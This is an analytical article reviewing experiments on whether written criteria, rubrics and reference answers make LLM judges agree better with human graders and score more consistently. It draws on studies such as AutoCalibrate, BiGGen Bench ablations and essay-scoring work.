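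Brimi had asked each teacher to devise a 100-point rubric from the same seven qualities, so the point values differed between teachers. One teacher gave 9 points out of 14 for work at the "effective" level, which is 64%, below the district's pass mark of 70. The essay also argued that abortion should be illegal, so some teachers may have graded the opinion. The experiment had no comparison group without training, so it can't show whether the criteria helped.

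Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) tested this more directly in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*. They wrote two essays on economic globalization. One was fluent but did not properly answer the question, and the other answered every part of it but contained 20 deliberate errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Separate groups of education and business students graded each essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one.

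| Essay | Graders | Mean without rubric | Mean with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but incomplete | Education students | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| Complete but full of errors | Education students | 72.8 | 58.5 |
| Fluent but incomplete | Business students | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Complete but full of errors | Business students | 73.1 | 59.2 |

The rubric lowered every average, and it lowered the complete essay's more than the fluent essay's. Among the education students, the fluent essay's lead grew from 6.8 to 9.5 points, while among the business students, the complete essay's lead shrank from 5.3 to 0.8 points.

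The rubric gave only 10 of its 100 points to writing mechanics. Even a zero for mechanics would have left the complete essay with 90, so the graders must have taken more than 30 points off for content that Rezaei and Lovorn considered worth a high score. Spelling and grammar still affected how graders judged everything else, even though the rubric stated the weights. Some of the change could have come from reading the essay a second time, because everyone graded without the rubric first. Rezaei and Lovorn concluded that rubrics may not improve grading unless the graders are well trained.

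These two experiments give reason not to expect much from a list of criteria, but they don't overturn the more favourable reviews. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 27 publications that criticized rubrics and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong.

### Where the comparison with LLM judges breaks down

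The evidence from human graders is much more relevant to disagreement between different LLM judges than to disagreement between runs of the same judge. People grade by standards formed by different teachers, jobs and tastes, while runs of one model share the same learned parameters. If the prompt is also the same, their scores can differ only because of randomness in how the model generates its answer or small variations in the computation.

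The human graders' figure of 0.31 does not predict how well two language models will agree. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, so two of them may have more in common than a lawyer and a physicist do.

The nearest human equivalent of a second run is a teacher who marks the same paper twice. Early studies of this also found poor consistency. In a 1930 study by Eells, 61 teachers regraded answers to geography and history questions after 11 weeks, and the estimated reliability was between 0.25 and 0.51. In a 1925 study by Hulten, 30 English teachers regraded five compositions after two months, and 20% of the results changed from a pass to a fail or the reverse. Grading seems to be more consistent with a rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn cite Jonsson and Svingby as finding a consistency of about 0.70 when the same person grades twice, which is higher than the agreement between different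 people.

But a teacher who grades the same work again after 11 weeks has read other students' work in the meantime, and may be more tired or half remember the first mark. A model that starts a fresh run retains nothing from the previous one. Eells and Hulten measured how far a person's standard drifts, while repeated runs measure the randomness of a judge that has not changed.

Human graders also learn standards through discussion and supervision. In a 1924 study by Ashbaugh, 55 education students graded an arithmetic paper, and their marks varied less after they discussed the results and worked out a points scheme together. A letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Letters to the Editor* attributes the reliable marking of one board's examinations to readers having the same instructions and working together for several days under supervisors who wanted uniform marking. An LLM judge usually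 gets only a prompt, which can include most of what Jonsson and Svingby recommended, such as separate criteria, topic-specific details and example answers with scores. But a prompt cannot replace a supervisor who notices and corrects a grader's misunderstanding of a criterion before the real marking begins.

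## The 2023 experiment behind the claim

In September 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed AutoCalibrate, a method that finds texts GPT-4 scored differently from human experts, shows them to GPT-4, and has it revise the scoring criteria. The method doesn't change the model itself, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders can only prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested the claim about missing guidelines by deleting the final criteria from the prompt and measuring how far GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell.

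### How AutoCalibrate works

The method searches for the criteria that make GPT-4's scores correlate best with the experts' scores. It runs a separate search for each quality, such as the coherence or fluency of summaries.

1. Researchers collect texts that human experts have already scored.
2. GPT-4 sees a small random sample of these texts with their scores, and infers the criteria behind them. It does this many times with different samples.
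3. GPT-4 scores the expert-scored texts with each draft in turn. The drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts' go through to the next step.
4. For each surviving draft, GPT-4 sees some of the texts on which it strongly disagreed with the experts. It then rewords the criteria or adds details to them.
5. GPT-4 scores the texts again with the revised criteria, and the set with the highest correlation wins.

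For summaries, Liu and colleagues used five sample sizes, from 4 to 12 texts. They took four random samples of each size, with three drafts per sample, for a total of 60 drafts for each quality. The settings for the revision step would produce another 24 versions of every surviving draft. Sample size made little difference on most datasets, and 8 to 12 scored texts were enough to produce good criteria.

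The drafting prompt instructs GPT-4 to infer the criteria the experts used. The resulting criteria are a guess based on the experts' scores, and may differ from any definition the experts would have written down. In one case, GPT-4 revised its criteria for the fluency of news summaries after seeing its disagreements with the experts. It added that a summary should use the right genre and format, and should not be a list of bullet points, which someone defining fluency from scratch might well not think of. The Spearman correlation with the experts rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

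### What the criteria added

The experiments covered six datasets and three tasks. In NewsRoom and SummEval, GPT-4 scored summaries of news articles on a scale of 1 to 5. In SFRES and SFHOT, it scored sentences generated from structured data on a scale of 1 to 6. In the two QAGS datasets, which test for made-up facts, GPT-4 was prompted to give a summary a 1 if it was factually consistent with its article and a 0 if not.

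The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human scores. Liu and colleagues state that the two prompts differed only in that one omitted the criteria.

| Task | Without criteria | With criteria | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsRoom summaries | 0.578 | 0.638 | 0.060 |
| SummEval summaries | 0.493 | 0.529 | 0.036 |
| Data-to-text (SFRES and SFHOT) | 0.344 | 0.382 | 0.038 |
| Factual consistency (QAGS) | 0.643 | 0.703 | 0.060 |

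The correlation rose in all 14 combinations of dataset and quality that these averages cover. The gains are modest, but on NewsRoom the criteria were enough to lift GPT-4 above BARTScore, an older metric that uses a much smaller model and had a correlation of 0.619.

It is unclear which qualities benefit most. Relevance gained the most and fluency the least on NewsRoom, but the reverse was true on SummEval.

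Most of the improvement came before the revision step. When Liu and colleagues skipped revision, the NewsRoom average was 0.614, so they still got about 60% of the full gain. On QAGS, they got about three quarters of it. They also tried adding a list of evaluation steps to the SummEval prompt, but the average correlation was 0.523 with or without the steps, perhaps because the criteria already covered what the judge should look for.

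#### General descriptions and descriptions of each score

GPT-4 wrote its criteria in two styles. Some drafts described the typical traits of good texts and of bad texts, and others described what a text must be like to earn each score. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two styles in how well the resulting scores correlated with the experts' scores.

This result is possible even if the main fault of a range-only prompt is that it leaves the scores undefined. Level descriptions mostly set the cutoffs between scores, and moving a cutoff cannot reverse the order of two texts, so it has little effect on a Spearman correlation.

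Liu and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each article's summaries and then averaged the correlations, so a judge could score one article's summaries harshly and the next article's generously without lowering the average. Their result suggests that a judge can rank texts without descriptions of each score level, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions help a judge give the right score.

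Most of the criteria were between 60 and 600 words long, and there were good ones throughout that range. Shorter criteria tended to work better for judging the fluency and coherence of summaries, and longer ones for informativeness and factual consistency. Liu and colleagues capped each draft at 768 tokens, or very roughly 600 English words, so the upper end of the range is probably weak evidence of how much guidance a judge can use.

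### Tuned criteria and ordinary rubrics

The experiment compares an untuned prompt with criteria chosen for their agreement with experts. The gap between them therefore measures what AutoCalibrate adds, and an ordinary rubric might add much less. Later studies have removed untuned criteria from judges' prompts, which is closer to normal use.

The tuning may also have inflated the gap, because Liu and colleagues used the expert-scored texts to draft the criteria, filter them and choose the winner. Their appendix lists the temperature, sample sizes and token limits for every task, but the paper doesn't give the number of expert-scored texts or mention separate test data.

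If they chose and tested the criteria on the same texts, some of the gain is luck. Suppose 60 drafts are equally good and would each have a correlation of 0.58 on a very large set of texts. On a smaller set, their measured correlations might vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the drafts varied independently, the highest of the 60 correlations would be about 0.626 on average. That apparent gain of 0.046 would be three quarters of the NewsRoom gain, and it would vanish on new texts. The 0.02 is only illustrative, and drafts tested on the same texts would tend to score higher or lower together, which shrinks the effect. Testing on texts that weren't used for tuning would remove the effect, but the criteria would still be fitted to one group of experts.

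Liu and colleagues warned that poorly made criteria can lower agreement with experts. They cited *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023), which concluded that prompt design was a crucial factor in how well ChatGPT's scores worked.

G-Eval, an earlier GPT-4 judge, comes closest to using an ordinary rubric in Liu and colleagues' results, because its prompt includes a hand-written definition of the quality being scored. Its average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.514, about halfway between GPT-4 without criteria and GPT-4 with tuned criteria. On QAGS it was 0.611, lower than GPT-4 without criteria. The comparison is rough because G-Eval also averages 20 responses per text and differs in other ways, but it gives little reason to credit hand-written criteria with the full gains in the table.

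#### Changes to the scores themselves

Some of the criteria also changed which scores the judge could give. The QAGS prompt allows only 1 and 0, but the criteria Liu and colleagues print for QAGS-CNN, one of the two datasets, also describe scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With five scores, a judge can separate summaries that it would have to treat as equal if it had only two. QAGS-CNN had the largest gain of the 14 comparisons, from 0.649 to 0.744.

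On QAGS-XSUM, the other dataset, the gain was only from 0.637 to 0.662. The Pearson and Spearman correlations there equal each other, with or without criteria, as they must when the judge and the humans each use only two scores. The extra scores may therefore explain much of the difference between the datasets. The printed criteria for data-to-text also add half points such as 4.5.

The data-to-text prompt also gives two conflicting score ranges, 1 to 6 and, in its last line, 1 to 5. If Liu and colleagues ran it as printed, criteria that described a 6 would have helped resolve the conflict, and the judge without criteria would have lacked that help. The prompts for summaries and data-to-text also include an instruction to follow the scoring criteria. If only the criteria were removed, that instruction remained in the prompt with no criteria to follow.

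The criteria may still have helped. On QAGS-XSUM, the prompt without criteria already explained both scores, and neither extra scores nor a contradictory range can account for the gain from adding criteria. However, that gain is one of the smallest in the study.

### The evidence for inconsistency

Liu and colleagues measured only how well GPT-4's scores matched human ones. They set the temperature to 0 and reported no repeated runs, so their results cannot show whether criteria make a judge more consistent. They rely on Lu and colleagues for the claim that missing guidelines cause inconsistent scores.

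An early version of that paper gives an example in which ChatGPT scored the same translation three times and returned 98, 95 and 100. Lu and colleagues suggested that randomness in the model could be the cause, and called the lack of clearly stated criteria "another possible reason". They recommended specific guidelines as a remedy, but did not rerun the example with guidelines to see whether the scores became more consistent.

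The experiment consisted of three runs on one translation, and the cause given for the varying scores was a guess. In a later version of the paper, the same example appears under a heading about temperature control. Lu and colleagues no longer mention missing criteria there, and instead recommend setting the temperature at or near zero. The citation therefore supports the observation that ChatGPT's scores varied, but barely supports Liu and colleagues' explanation.

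#### Direct scoring and error analysis

The main experiments in Lu and colleagues' paper compare direct scoring from 0 to 100 with the error-listing procedure, which they call error analysis prompting. In the first of two requests, the judge lists major errors (real mistakes of translation or grammar) and minor errors (small imperfections). In the second, it deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a translation without errors scores 0 and all others score below 0.

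In one example, a customer asks in Chinese about an order. The human reference is "May I ask what the status of the order is now?" and the machine translation is "Please ask, what is the order situation now?" Human experts counted "Please ask" as a major error and "situation" as a minor one, giving the translation a score of −6.

Lu and colleagues gave this translation to four OpenAI judges. With direct scoring, GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 gave it 70, the other version of GPT-3.5 gave it 90, and an older model, text-davinci-003, gave it 85. With error analysis in two requests, GPT-4 found the same number of major and minor errors as the experts and gave it −6. Both versions of GPT-3.5 counted two major errors, for −10, and text-davinci-003 counted one, for −5. The prompt fixed the weight of each kind of error, but the judges still found different errors.

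On larger sets of translations, the benefit of error analysis depended heavily on the judge. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each judge's scores and expert scores for individual translations. Kendall correlation compares translations two at a time, and it is higher when the judge and the experts order more of the pairs the same way.

| Judge | Translations | Direct scoring | Error analysis |
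|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three language pairs | 0.246 | 0.336 |
| text-davinci-003 | three language pairs | 0.336 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4 | 600 from Chinese to English | 0.449 | 0.460 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Chinese to English | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| Llama 2 70B, with extra training in mathematical reasoning | Chinese to English | 0.221 | 0.374 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that error analysis suits models that are good at step-by-step reasoning, and that GPT-4 gained little because it could already judge translations well. Both explanations fit the figures, but neither has much to do with missing criteria.

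#### A closer test in the same results

The same paper reports results for several of Kocmi and Federmann's prompts. Two of these prompts test written descriptions more directly than error analysis does. Both use a 0 to 100 range and label its two ends. One also describes two points in between, one where some of the meaning is preserved and one where most of it is.

Lu and colleagues report results for both prompts with three judges, each with and without a reference translation. For individual translations, the two extra descriptions improved the Kendall correlation in five of the six comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.050. The largest improvement was for GPT-3.5-Turbo with a reference, where the correlation rose from 0.246 to 0.296, more than half of the gain from the whole error analysis procedure. The correlation fell by 0.024 for text-davinci-003 with a reference.

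This evidence supports the claim about alignment better than the passage on ChatGPT's varying scores supports the claim about consistency. But it only covers agreement on individual translations. The fuller prompt ranked whole translation systems more accurately in three of the six comparisons and less accurately in the other three.

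## Experiments that remove criteria from the prompt

Liu and colleagues tuned their criteria to match experts' scores, so their results are a poor guide to ordinary rubrics. Two later experiments used criteria that came with existing datasets, and their results seem to disagree. Yamauchi and colleagues found that removing the criteria clearly lowered a judge's agreement with people, while Murugadoss and colleagues found that adding a full rubric usually raised it only a little.

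Much of the difference seems to come from the criteria. Yamauchi and colleagues removed criteria specific to each question, while Murugadoss and colleagues mostly added descriptions of familiar qualities such as fluency.

### Removing task-specific criteria

Yamauchi and colleagues used BiGGen Bench, a test set with nine kinds of task, including reasoning and tool use, and hand-written criteria for each question. If a question asked for a three-day itinerary on a fixed budget, for example, the criterion might be whether the plan keeps to the budget. The judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, wrote feedback on each response and then scored it from 1 to 5. Each judge did this five times.

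The table shows how well the average of the five scores correlated with human scores. It also gives Krippendorff's alpha, which here measures how closely the five scores agreed with one another.

| Prompt includes | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: alpha | Llama 3.1: correlation | Llama 3.1: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
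| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.075 when the prompt still had a reference answer and by 0.151 when it did not. For Llama, the drops were 0.086 with a reference answer and 0.235 without one. Criteria and reference answers therefore seem to give a judge some of the same information. A judge can infer some of what the question requires from an answer that deserves full marks, so it depends less on the criteria when it has one.

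The prompt without criteria was the adapted MT-Bench prompt, which still names six general qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, so a prompt with only a score range might have done worse. The missing criteria also may not account for the whole loss, because the adapted prompt asked for a short explanation instead of detailed feedback.

Yamauchi and colleagues also tried removing only some of the level descriptions. The judges' scores correlated most strongly with human scores when the prompt described only scores 1 and 5, although judges that saw all five descriptions did almost as well. The middle descriptions are often the hardest to write because neighbouring levels differ so little, so leaving them out would save a lot of work if the result held for other tasks.

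#### Consistency without criteria

Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference answer and had it write feedback before scoring. Its scores were just as repeatable without the criteria as with them (alpha was 0.91 in both cases), but they agreed less with people's scores. This is evidence against the claim that missing guidelines make a judge inconsistent, though the result changed when GPT-4o scored without writing feedback.

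They ran the same test on EvalBiasBench, which mixes correct answers with ones likely to trigger a judge's biases. GPT-4o itself wrote the criteria for this dataset, which were meant to lower the scores of the biased answers. The table shows GPT-4o's alpha on both datasets.

| Prompt includes | BiGGen Bench, feedback first | BiGGen Bench, score only | EvalBiasBench, feedback first | EvalBiasBench, score only |
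|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.855 |
| Reference answer only | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Criteria only | 0.921 | 0.910 | 0.869 | 0.647 |
| Neither | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.811 | 0.650 |

On BiGGen Bench, removing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.912 to 0.818 when GPT-4o gave only a score. Writing feedback first may have helped it settle on a standard before choosing a score. On EvalBiasBench, removing the criteria made no difference when the judge gave only a score, while removing the reference answer lowered alpha by about 0.2. When the judge also gave feedback, removing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.865 to 0.839. Yamauchi and colleagues call this drop noticeable, but it is small compared with the effect of removing the reference answer.

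Yamauchi and colleagues don't report how widely the scores spread, so the drop in alpha on BiGGen Bench may partly reflect a narrower range of scores.

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to trivial wording changes but improved reliability only marginally. Reliability here means the share of variation in the texts' estimated quality that reflects real differences between the texts.

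### Naming a quality and describing its levels

Murugadoss and colleagues compared their bare prompt, the prompt that adds only the name of a quality, and the full rubric. They tested 34 qualities across eight datasets, without reference answers. They averaged 20 scores from the same judge for each text, so the results don't show whether rubrics make a judge more consistent.

The table shows the average Pearson correlation with human scores.

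| Judge | Bare prompt | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the quality added an average of 0.037 across the six judges, and the rest of the rubric added another 0.017. For GPT-4 Turbo, almost all of the gain came from the name. The two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, gained more from the definition and level descriptions. Phi-3 gained 0.043 from the name and then lost 0.033 with the full rubric.

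Naming a quality in the prompt helps partly because it tells the judge what the human graders were rating. They might have given a story a 5 for coherence and a 2 for empathy. Given the bare prompt, which mentions neither quality, the judge produces one overall rating. Murugadoss and colleagues compared that rating with both human scores, and it could not match both when they differed.

#### Where descriptions helped and where they hurt

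The next table gives the results for each dataset, averaged across judges.

| Dataset | Texts | Bare prompt | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter | stories | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Hanna | stories | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| Roscoe | step-by-step reasoning | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| SummEval | news summaries | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| TopicalChat | conversations | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
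| FLASK | answers to knowledge and problem-solving questions | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| InstruSum | summaries written to specific instructions | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| OpinSummEval | summaries of reviews | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |

Giving the judge the full rubric instead of just the name of the quality raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.07 on the story and reasoning datasets. On the other five datasets, it made almost no difference or slightly lowered the correlation. The story datasets include less common qualities, such as surprise and empathy, and familiar words with unusual definitions. For example, the rubric for "logicality" is about whether a story obeys common sense. A judge that sees only the word might instead check the plot for contradictions and give a high score to an absurd but consistent story.

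On SummEval, AutoCalibrate's tuned criteria raised correlation by 0.036 over a prompt that already named the quality being scored. The ordinary rubric raised it by only 0.007. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges and different kinds of correlation, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that tuning accounts for much of AutoCalibrate's gain.

Averages also hide large changes for individual qualities. The full rubric raised the correlation from 0.749 to 0.928 on harmlessness but lowered it from 0.444 to 0.339 on insightfulness. The same rubric could also help one judge and hurt another. On groundedness, which is whether a conversational reply draws on the supplied facts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation rose from 0.242 to 0.274 while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 0.365 to 0.318. Murugadoss and colleagues do not explain these losses. They may occur because a definition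 narrower than the judge's default interpretation of a quality moves its scores away from those of people who relied partly on intuition.

A rubric can't make up for a judge's inability to do the task it is grading. On logical correctness, which includes mathematics and coding, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. All the judges except GPT-4 mostly gave high scores, even to wrong solutions. A reference answer can show a judge whether a particular proof is correct, which a definition of correctness doesn't do. This may help explain why reference answers were useful to the judges on BiGGen Bench.

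#### Scoring without a prompt

Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts by their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, based on the task and the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it is about 2.8. A lower value means a more predictable text. The calculation involves no scale, no criteria and no request for a judgment.

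Perplexity sometimes correlated more strongly with human scores than prompted scores did. For fluency, its correlation was 0.430, while none of the three prompts exceeded 0.314. For readability, it was 0.731, while the best prompt reached 0.341. Perplexity also outperformed the full rubric for Mistral 7B and for Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade text.

This makes sense for qualities that concern the surface of a text. Models learn from large amounts of competent prose, so they assign higher probabilities to a grammatical sentence in a common style than to a garbled one. Perplexity can also take any value above 1, so it can distinguish two texts that a judge would each give a 4. But a false statement can be just as fluent as a true one. On Roscoe, where people had looked for errors in reasoning, perplexity's correlation was only 0.159, compared with 0.392 for the full rubric.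 Its reported correlation of 1.000 for harmlessness probably reflects a tiny sample, since any two points lie on a straight line.

If a judge with a fluency rubric produces scores that correlate with human ones, it may have applied the rubric, or it may have given higher scores to text that resembles its training data. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which, since perplexity did better without any rubric.

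### Why the results differ

Reference answers do not explain why Yamauchi and colleagues found a larger effect. Murugadoss and colleagues supplied none, so the fairest comparison is with Yamauchi and colleagues' BiGGen Bench judges that also had none. Adding the criteria improved GPT-4o's result by 0.151 in that setting. In Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment, the full rubric improved GPT-4 Turbo's result by only 0.055, even compared with the bare prompt.

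A better explanation is that a written criterion helps less when the judge could have guessed most of it. A model has seen the word "fluency" in many contexts and probably understands it much as most graders do, so a definition adds little. But a judge couldn't infer from a list of general qualities that a particular itinerary must stay within its budget, or how heavily to penalize one that doesn't. The results from Murugadoss and colleagues show a milder version of the same pattern, with larger gains on stories and reasoning than on summaries and conversations.

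In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that judges were better at picking out good answers with a rubric written for each medical question than with a shared rubric or no rubric.

This explanation is an inference, because the two experiments also used different judges, texts and prompts. A direct test would use one set of task-specific criteria to compare judges given only the name of each criterion with judges also given its definition or level descriptions.

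Both experiments may also have underestimated level descriptions, because they measured alignment only by correlation, which mostly misses improvements in the cutoffs between scores.

### Results with newer judges

Newer models have since replaced all the judges in both experiments. The closest test with recent models is in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which used ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. For each sentence, 10 to 15 people also gave ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

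Even the shortest prompt named the quality and labelled points on the scale, such as "very negative", "neutral" and "very positive". The medium prompt described the two ends of the scale and gave three scored examples. The long prompt described every level and added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of adding detail about a quality that every prompt already names.

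The table shows how well the judges matched the average human rating. Alpha here measures agreement between a judge and people, and the mean absolute error is in points on the 7-point scale.

| Prompt | Sentiment: error | Toxicity: error | Toxicity: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.910 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.916 |
| Long | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.941 |

For sentiment, alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 with all three prompts, so the extra detail made almost no difference. For toxicity, the long prompt cut the average error by about a quarter. People agreed with one another less about toxicity than about sentiment, so there was more to clarify in the instructions. Much of the gain in alpha for toxicity came from judges using an unusual range of −3 to 3, on which they tended to rate sentences as more toxic than people did when given shorter prompts.

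Most of the improvement on toxicity came between the medium and long prompts, whereas on BiGGen Bench, describing only the lowest and highest scores was enough. Measuring absolute error instead of correlation may explain part of this difference, but the extra examples and reasoning steps in the long prompt could also have produced the toxicity improvement.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the judges mark 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with the amount of detail in the prompt, but the share of errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell from 81.3% with the short prompt to 52.4% with the long one. The long prompt included a rule that one critical error makes a whole response incorrect, even if its final answer looks plausible. Written criteria can make a judge stricter without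 making it noticeably more accurate. These figures are approximate, because each judge made only about 21 errors on average and the judges' own consensus decided most of the labels.

The researchers recommend minimal prompts by default. That fits their sentiment results, but their toxicity results are a good reason to write more detailed instructions for qualities that people find hard to agree on.

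Criteria made a much larger difference to judgments of long-form writing. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on pairs of texts that experts had scored, and counted how often it scored the experts' preferred text higher.

| Prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Editing | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
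| Without reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered the judge's performance by 10 to 20 percentage points, so a capable judge can still depend on written criteria. Removing the reference text caused a larger drop on every task, the opposite of what Yamauchi and colleagues found.

The way Feng and colleagues built the tasks may explain this. They started with professional texts and worked backwards to instructions that could have produced them. The instructions for writing from scratch were typically a few dozen words long, while the references ran to well over a thousand and contained many details of style and structure that the instructions left out. Without the reference, GPT-5.2 scored 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

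### When people and judges share guidelines

Human graders often worked from the same guidelines that researchers later gave to the LLM judges. Murugadoss and colleagues took their rubrics from the annotation guidelines of the eight datasets, so the full rubric contained the standard the graders had been asked to apply. A judge given the bare prompt had to match the graders' scores without those guidelines.

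The overlap is even easier to see in the toxicity experiment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's human raters were told that a score of 1 meant "Not at all toxic (completely neutral, harmless, or descriptive)", and the medium prompt used the same words for the judges. The examples in the prompts also came from sentences that people had already rated. Yamauchi and colleagues do not say what instructions BiGGen Bench's human graders received, so the extent of the overlap there is unclear.

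Liu and colleagues proposed giving the model the graders' guidelines, which makes sense when the goal is to reproduce the work of those trained graders. But the resulting gain measures how much the judge benefits from knowing one group's standard. It doesn't show that written criteria make a judge better at recognizing quality in general, or that a judge without them has poor judgment. A person who had never seen the guidelines might also disagree with the trained graders, and neither of the two main experiments included such a person for comparison.

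It also means that a new rubric may not bring a judge closer to old human scores, even if the rubric is an improvement. Suppose the human graders followed guidelines that rewarded detail, and a company now wants short answers. A judge that followed the new rubric perfectly would agree less with the old scores than a judge that ignored it.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve rubrics that human graders had already used. Five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied each rubric, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the clauses on which the five disagreed most. On SummEval, this raised agreement between the judges (alpha) from 0.577 to about 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect on agreement, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten.

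The judges' agreement with human experts did not improve. The Kendall correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On two other datasets, covering medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

The judges may have converged on an interpretation that people do not share. The experts had scored the summaries under the original, vaguer wording, so their scores may instead reflect their own interpretations of it. Han and Kim would have needed new human scores based on the rewritten rubric to distinguish between these explanations.

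## Experiments on marking student essays

Exam boards and other organizations have released thousands of student essays with human marks and the rubrics the markers used. Researchers can give an LLM judge the same rubric, a shortened version or no rubric, and see how its marks change.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement varied widely, with quadratic weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. The studies used different models, essays and rubrics, so the range doesn't show the effect of a rubric. The experiments below are more useful for that because they vary the prompt and keep the essays the same.

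Most of these experiments report quadratic weighted kappa (kappa, from here on). Unlike the correlations in most of the earlier experiments, kappa falls when a judge is consistently harsher or more generous than human markers.

### Marking with only a score range

In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025), four LLM judges marked 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. Their prompts contained the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or just the instruction "Rate the response on a scale of 0 to 5." The last prompt is close to range-only, though like the others it also included the essay question and described a high-stakes exam for second-language learners.

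Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts significantly better with a rubric than without one. The short rubric worked nearly as well as the full one, which raised kappa by less than 0.01 more for Claude and Llama and made no significant further difference for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with no rubric, and its agreement fell as the rubric became more detailed. Kappas were around 0.6, below the 0.8 to 0.9 that Yoshida gives as typical for two experts.

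The design may hide some benefits of the longer rubric. The published expert marks have only three levels, so Yoshida converted each judge's score to low (below 3), medium (3) or high (above 3). The comparison therefore can't show whether a rubric helped a judge tell a 4 from a 5. The prompt without a rubric may also have been slightly confusing, because it still included an instruction to follow "the rubric below".

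Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, using the TOEFL essays and one question from ASAP, a collection of essays by American school students. Their simplest prompt asked the judge to "rate the response on a scale of 1 to 6", or 1 to 5 for TOEFL. They also had the judge rewrite each rubric repeatedly after seeing where its marks differed from human ones, much as AutoCalibrate does. The table gives kappa before and after the rewriting.

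| Starting point | ASAP: before | ASAP: after | TOEFL: before | TOEFL: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score range only | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Simplified rubric | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Official rubric | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

On the ASAP essays, the prompt that gave only a score range was clearly the worst, which supports Liu and colleagues' claim about alignment. But on the TOEFL essays, it was almost as good as a prompt with either rubric.

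Rewriting helped most when the judge started with only a score range. On ASAP, the official rubric raised the range-only result by 0.09, and the rewritten prompt raised it by 0.31. The ASAP test had only 179 essays, so the exact figures are uncertain. Harada and colleagues revised the rubrics using 100 essays, chose the best version using another 100, and ran the final test on separate essays, so the gain can't come from testing on the essays used for tuning. The official rubric describes the standard markers were meant to apply, while the rewritten one also reflects the marks they gave.

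### One overall mark or several trait marks

In essay research, "traits" are the qualities that an analytic rubric marks separately, such as grammar or organization. Rubric descriptions seem to affect trait marks differently than they affect a single overall mark.

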